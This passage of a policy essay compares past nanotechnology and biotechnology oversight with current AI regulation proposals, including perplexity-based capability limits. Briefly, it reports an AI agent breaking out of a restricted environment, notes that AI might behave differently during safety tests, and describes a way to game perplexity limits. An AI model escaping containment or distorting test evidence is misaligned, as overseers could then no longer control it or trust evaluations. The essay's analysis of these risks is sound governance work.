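In June 2011, four months after the proposal appeared, the White House issued principles for regulating nanotechnology. John Holdren, Cass Sunstein and Islam Siddiqui issued the memorandum for OSTP, the White House budget office and the US Trade Representative. It called for a "balanced, science-based approach" that would protect health and the environment without "prejudging new technologies" or unnecessarily hindering innovation. It also called for a working group to help agencies coordinate their terminology and influence research. There is no sign that the memorandum was a response to the 2011 paper.

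When the new group formed, a subcommittee under OSTP already had four working groups on nanotechnology, including one on health and environmental effects and another on public engagement. Fatehi and colleagues complained that none of these bodies had considered the problems of testing nanomedicines in people. They recommended two new bodies within the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, the NIH and NIOSH.

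The first was a working group of officials from those three agencies, the EPA, OSHA and the federal office that protects research participants. It would coordinate the agencies and share information, including companies' confidential data. The second was a public committee of experts and other interested parties that would advise the working group and the health secretary. Together they would identify which nanomedicines raised unusual concerns and write a list of points for researchers and local review boards to consider. Oversight could then "ratchet up or down" as knowledge improved. Local biosafety committees would review only trials that raised significant concerns or uncertainty about workers, bystanders or the environment.

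The 2012 plan was more practical than the 2011 one. The health secretary could have created the public committee by order, or used a subcommittee of an existing panel. Separating the committee from the officials also eased the conflict between openness and confidentiality. Federal law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to announce their meetings and hold them in public, whereas officials could discuss trade secrets "behind closed doors". But the public would have had a smaller role, because its representatives would only advise the officials who helped decide the mix of rules, rather than citizens sitting on the deciding entity as proposed in 2011.

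The government does not appear to have created either of these bodies, or the broader entity proposed in 2011. Agencies continued to coordinate through the NNI. *Nanotechnology-driven strategies to overcome azole resistance in Phoma arachidicola*, a review of nanotechnology for controlling a plant fungus, describes NNI work on exposure, health, the environment and risk management. It also says the FDA still assesses nanomaterials case by case under existing laws.

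Wolf was still arguing for coordination more than a decade later. *Anticipating Biopreservation Technologies that Pause Biological Time* (Wolf, Pruett and colleagues, 2024) examined methods of storing organs at very low temperatures, some of which use nanoparticles to help rewarm the organs. One federal agency manages organ transplantation, while the FDA regulates human tissues but not whole organs for transplant, so it is unclear who should ensure that a stored organ is safe. Wolf and colleagues recommended shared terminology and more exchange between the groups working on these technologies. They also cited Kuzma's argument that the existing system has no place for broader analysis of this kind, and that someone should create one.

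### The record in biotechnology

Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that the coordinating body explore an arrangement like the 1986 Coordinated Framework for biotechnology, though they acknowledged its weaknesses. Under the framework, the EPA, the FDA and the USDA share oversight of engineered products. Buchman and Kovak (2025) recount the history of the framework's coordinating committee in *A call for congressional action*. OSTP set up this committee, the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, in 1985 to share information, build consensus and make the agencies' reviews more consistent. Its members were senior staff from the three agencies, the NIH and the National Science Foundation.

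The committee's members disagreed about whether some organisms should be exempt from regulation. When the EPA proposed new rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act, other agencies on the committee asked the White House budget office to block them. The committee had no statutory authority and could not resolve the dispute, and by 1989 it had stopped functioning.

This history supports the 2011 paper's argument that coordination needs legal backing, but it also suggests that the power proposed in the paper was too weak. The agencies did take part in the biotechnology committee, but the committee had no way to reach a decision when they disagreed, and a rule requiring them to attend would not have provided one.

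Buchman and Kovak want Congress to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office with clear statutory authority. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. A bill introduced in April 2025 would put the office in the Executive Office of the President, with a director appointed by the president. Buchman and Kovak also want the law to define each agency's role and involve the agencies' chief lawyers in deciding who regulates a novel product. The 2011 paper contains nothing this specific about how to settle a dispute.

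But the office would have different priorities from the 2011 entity. Buchman and Kovak, one of whom works for the biotechnology company Novonesis, want it to speed up reviews, exempt low-risk products and keep the United States competitive. Their plan would coordinate agencies without giving citizens a share in decisions. They say the USDA, EPA and FDA have coordinated exceptionally well in recent years, which weakens the case for a new office. However, they argue that good working relationships may not survive staff changes.

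Kuzma, Cummings and Grieger (2026), in *Regulatory review and governance gaps for genetically engineered microbes*, are more worried than Buchman and Kovak about products that escape review. Both groups recommend a single portal where companies would submit applications to all the agencies. Buchman and Kovak mainly want to reduce the burden on developers, while Kuzma and colleagues also want to ensure that some agency looks at each product.

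PROVEN 40, a product containing gene-edited bacteria that supply nitrogen to maize, went on sale in the US, and no federal agency had to review its safety first. Farmers had used it on 5 million acres by 2023. The bacteria contain no genes from another genus, so the EPA's rules for new microbes did not apply, and the product was neither a pesticide nor a plant pest. The company says the FDA considered it in a voluntary consultation. A portal could expose a gap like this when a company applied, but it would not give any agency the power to act. To give the EPA that power, Kuzma and colleagues recommend extending its rules to microbes engineered with genes from their own genus.

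## What carries over to adaptive AI regulation

Adaptive regulation means making rules with a plan to revise them as evidence about a technology accumulates. Dynamic oversight and several recent proposals for AI fit this description. No AI proposal appears to cite the 2011 paper, though some writers on AI have drawn on other work about nanotechnology. The resemblance is inferred from the proposals' contents and is not a sign of influence.

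### What writers on AI took from nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley made the most direct link in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, they explained that they want AI developers to engage "early and often" with people who may not know the science but have other useful knowledge. Ramachandran and colleagues gave a similar reason for involving citizens. This advice about whom to consult doesn't address when to change a rule.

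The World Economic Forum article *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted that people had spent so long arguing about nanotechnology as a category instead of working out which risks were real. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. The FDA and the EPA had a version of this problem with their different size limits. AI regulators could repeat it by arguing over what counts as "frontier" AI or "superintelligence".

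*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) cites research on governing nanomaterials and argues that AI and its governance should "co-evolve". Gary Marchant, who had recommended starting with self-regulation for nanotechnology, later studied voluntary measures for AI. He and the ethicist Wendell Wallach also proposed "governance coordinating committees" for emerging technologies, including AI. Such a committee would follow a technology's development, look for gaps between the efforts of agencies, companies and campaign groups already working on it, and bring these groups together to fill them, but would not regulate anything itself.

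The committee is the most similar of these ideas to the 2011 coordinating entity, but it would lack that entity's proposed power to make agencies take part. The failure of the biotechnology committee in the 1980s suggests that a committee relying on persuasion would struggle with the hardest disputes.

In a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation, Michael Vermeer looked for precedents in nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Only genetic engineering overlaps with the Minnesota project's five cases.

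### Limits that can move

OpenAI has proposed something similar to rules that tighten or loosen. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do.

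Unlike the 2011 paper, this gives a condition for changing a rule. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Ramachandran and colleagues had left similar questions to negotiation.

AI regulators would also have to rely on a different kind of evidence. Under the 2011 proposal, regulators could relax a rule on a material once tests had shown that the same material was fairly safe. An AI company would exceed a limit to build a more capable model, which nobody could have tested yet. Results from existing models would help, but regulators would still have to judge how far those results applied to the new one.

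OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, to measure progress. Developers give the model a sample of text and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. If the sample has N tokens and pᵢ is the probability for token i, the average loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better prediction lowers the score, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

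Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Developers calculate loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to do things such as solve science problems and write code. A limit would therefore encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) illustrates what loss misses by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

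Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a simple way to cheat such a limit. A company could build a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test sample would then make the model's perplexity infinite, the worst possible score, so the model would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divided text into tokens or trained its model to do something other than predict the next token.

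The EPA had a comparable problem when some companies avoided its pesticide rules by dropping the claim that their nanoscale silver killed germs. In both cases, a company can change what the regulator looks at without making its product safer.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still support a perplexity limit as one part of a broader system. They expect that people would notice the worst cheating and could amend the standard over time. This resembles the reasoning behind dynamic oversight, but it requires a competent third party to judge what counts as cheating. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not name such a party when he first suggested the limit.

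Loosening an AI limit carries a risk that the 2011 paper did not need to address. While a limit is in force, companies can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang. If regulators then loosened the limit, capabilities could rise very quickly. Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay may still be worthwhile, and that regulators could lift the limit gradually.

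The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts some of this flexibility into law. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can change that threshold as technology improves. The Commission must also consider each year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending, and it can remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk. Ramachandran and colleagues wanted regulators to have a way to relax rules but did not work out the legal procedure.

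### Evidence and enforcement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for US legislation that rely more on hard oversight. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". The government could block a release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

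The remaining principles concern speed. Amodei wants a limit that prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, and legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. One option is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting a new model do this kind of research.

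Like life-cycle oversight, Amodei's plan would begin before a product goes on sale. This matters for AI because a company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. The plan would also deal with the main failure of the EPA's voluntary programme, which was that the agency depended on whatever companies chose to submit. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents.

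Evaluators inside a company could check such figures at their source. But their findings might lead the government to block a valuable model, which would give the company a reason to restrict what the evaluators see. Companies that shared exposure data with NIOSH faced a similar conflict. A legal right of access would protect AI evaluators better than an invitation from the company.

The plan also needs political support. When Amodei first called for a government power to block dangerous AI in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything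 they passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Voluntary commitments, coordination and the public

The US government currently favours soft oversight. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

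Audits could make the accord stronger than the largely unmonitored nanotechnology schemes that Abbott, Marchant and Corley reviewed. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can withdraw. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company's defection could endanger the public. He still thinks voluntary measures are useful, since a leading company's good practices can attract staff and customers, and its rivals then copy them. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also speeding up the race to build superintelligence, and that even its own safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

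In October 2026 Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). People this senior may be able to settle disputes that the biotechnology committee could not. But they are all government officials, whereas the 2011 entity would also have had outside members, including citizens.

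Neither company's plan gives the public a defined role. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but proposed no process for deciding. None of Amodei's five principles concerns public participation, although disclosing risks and incidents would give citizens more information. Both plans therefore match the 2011 proposal much more closely on evidence and adjustable rules than on sharing decisions with the public.

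### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference may be that nanoscale drugs and gene therapies already needed the FDA's permission, so dynamic oversight would have added to a mandatory system. The United States has no equivalent approval process for AI models. If soft measures failed, or a regulator relaxed an AI rule too early, the regulator would have much less to fall back on.

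AI also changes much faster than nanomaterial regulation did. The EPA took more than nine years to move from its voluntary programme to a compulsory reporting rule. Its inhalation study for new carbon nanotubes lasted 90 days, about as long as Amodei's suggested waiting period. A nanotube does not change during the study, but in the same time AI developers may have improved a model several times or used it to help build its successor. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that early government action on AI was already at least a year behind the technology.

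If a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can recall every copy. Nanoparticles released into a river can't be recalled either, but they can't be copied like files. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to control than either, because the developer can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once. But the developer can also change the model after testers have approved it, so regulators would need to decide which updates require a new test.

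AI also has a much wider range of uses than nanobiotechnology. A nanoparticle that carries a gene concerned five agencies, but a general-purpose model concerns almost every agency to some extent, because it may write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a single system for governing all AI is probably impossible for now, partly because governments will struggle to see what smaller developers are doing. It recommends concentrating on frontier systems. That would make the task more manageable, since only a few companies build them, but the regulator would depend on those companies for most of its evidence.

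Dynamic oversight was a plan for one country. A national ban on a nanomaterial can protect people in that country even if other countries still sell it, but a foreign AI model may be available to anyone with an internet connection. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that an AI moratorium would work only if every government and every AI firm complied. This objection is strongest against a complete halt, which Amodei also opposes. He would slow development at home and control chip exports to China. Altman and Brockman want companies to share the same limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They said that in September OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted environment, and that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

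*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) adds that advanced AI may act autonomously and adversarially. A nanoparticle, though it can have unexpected effects in the body, cannot recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. An adaptive system for regulating AI would have to allow for the possibility that the AI itself distorts the evidence.

### Should AI rules be adaptive?

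In one respect, the case for adaptive rules is stronger for AI than it was for nanobiotechnology, because AI changes faster and fixed rules go out of date sooner. A fixed rule based on GPT-4o's pretraining loss would have missed the improvement in o3. Adaptive rules also let a government act before it has conclusive evidence, since it can later relax a strict rule that proves unnecessary.

*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* acknowledges that adaptive governance has dangers, including weak oversight, uncertainty about the rules and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Uncertainty matters because training a frontier model is expensive, and a company may not start if the rules could change before it finishes. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing in advance what evidence would change a rule and when it will review the rule. Fixed laws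 also leave some uncertainty, because a legislature may replace them suddenly after an accident.

Regulatory capture is harder to prevent because agencies under dynamic oversight would negotiate with companies repeatedly, and a few AI companies have most of the expertise and data. These companies have also written some of the most detailed proposals. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. The proposals may still be sound, but the companies' role in writing them is a reason to have people with no stake in the companies design the tests and set the limits. Cohen told Stanton that governments need AI expertise "not owned by AI companies". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

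Rules that can be loosened may gradually become weak. The NIH's biotechnology panel was closed for reasons unrelated to any fall in risk, and an AI limit would come under similar pressure whenever a leading company approached it. Regulators could guard against this by requiring independent evidence to loosen a rule but not to tighten one quickly. However, this would make rules harder to relax, and Ramachandran and colleagues complained that oversight already tended to harden and was seldom relaxed. Another protection is to keep other laws in place. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

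Reviews may also come too late. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* recommends policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so that regulators would not have to negotiate again each time. This would save time only if capability could be measured reliably, and the dispute over perplexity shows how hard that is.

When a royal commission recommended adaptive governance for nanomaterials, Smith and Van Zwanenberg of the STEPS Centre, a British research group, questioned how adaptable it could be when innovation is path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices limit later ones. Once companies have built factories and customers rely on a product, changing course is expensive even if the evidence is clear. For AI, the equivalents include data centres, businesses that depend on a particular model, and published weights that nobody can withdraw. Ramachandran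 and colleagues accepted strict initial rules when regulators know little about a technology. The argument for starting with strict rules is strongest where later correction would be impossible, as with the release of a dangerous model's weights, and weaker for a hosted model that its developer can switch off.
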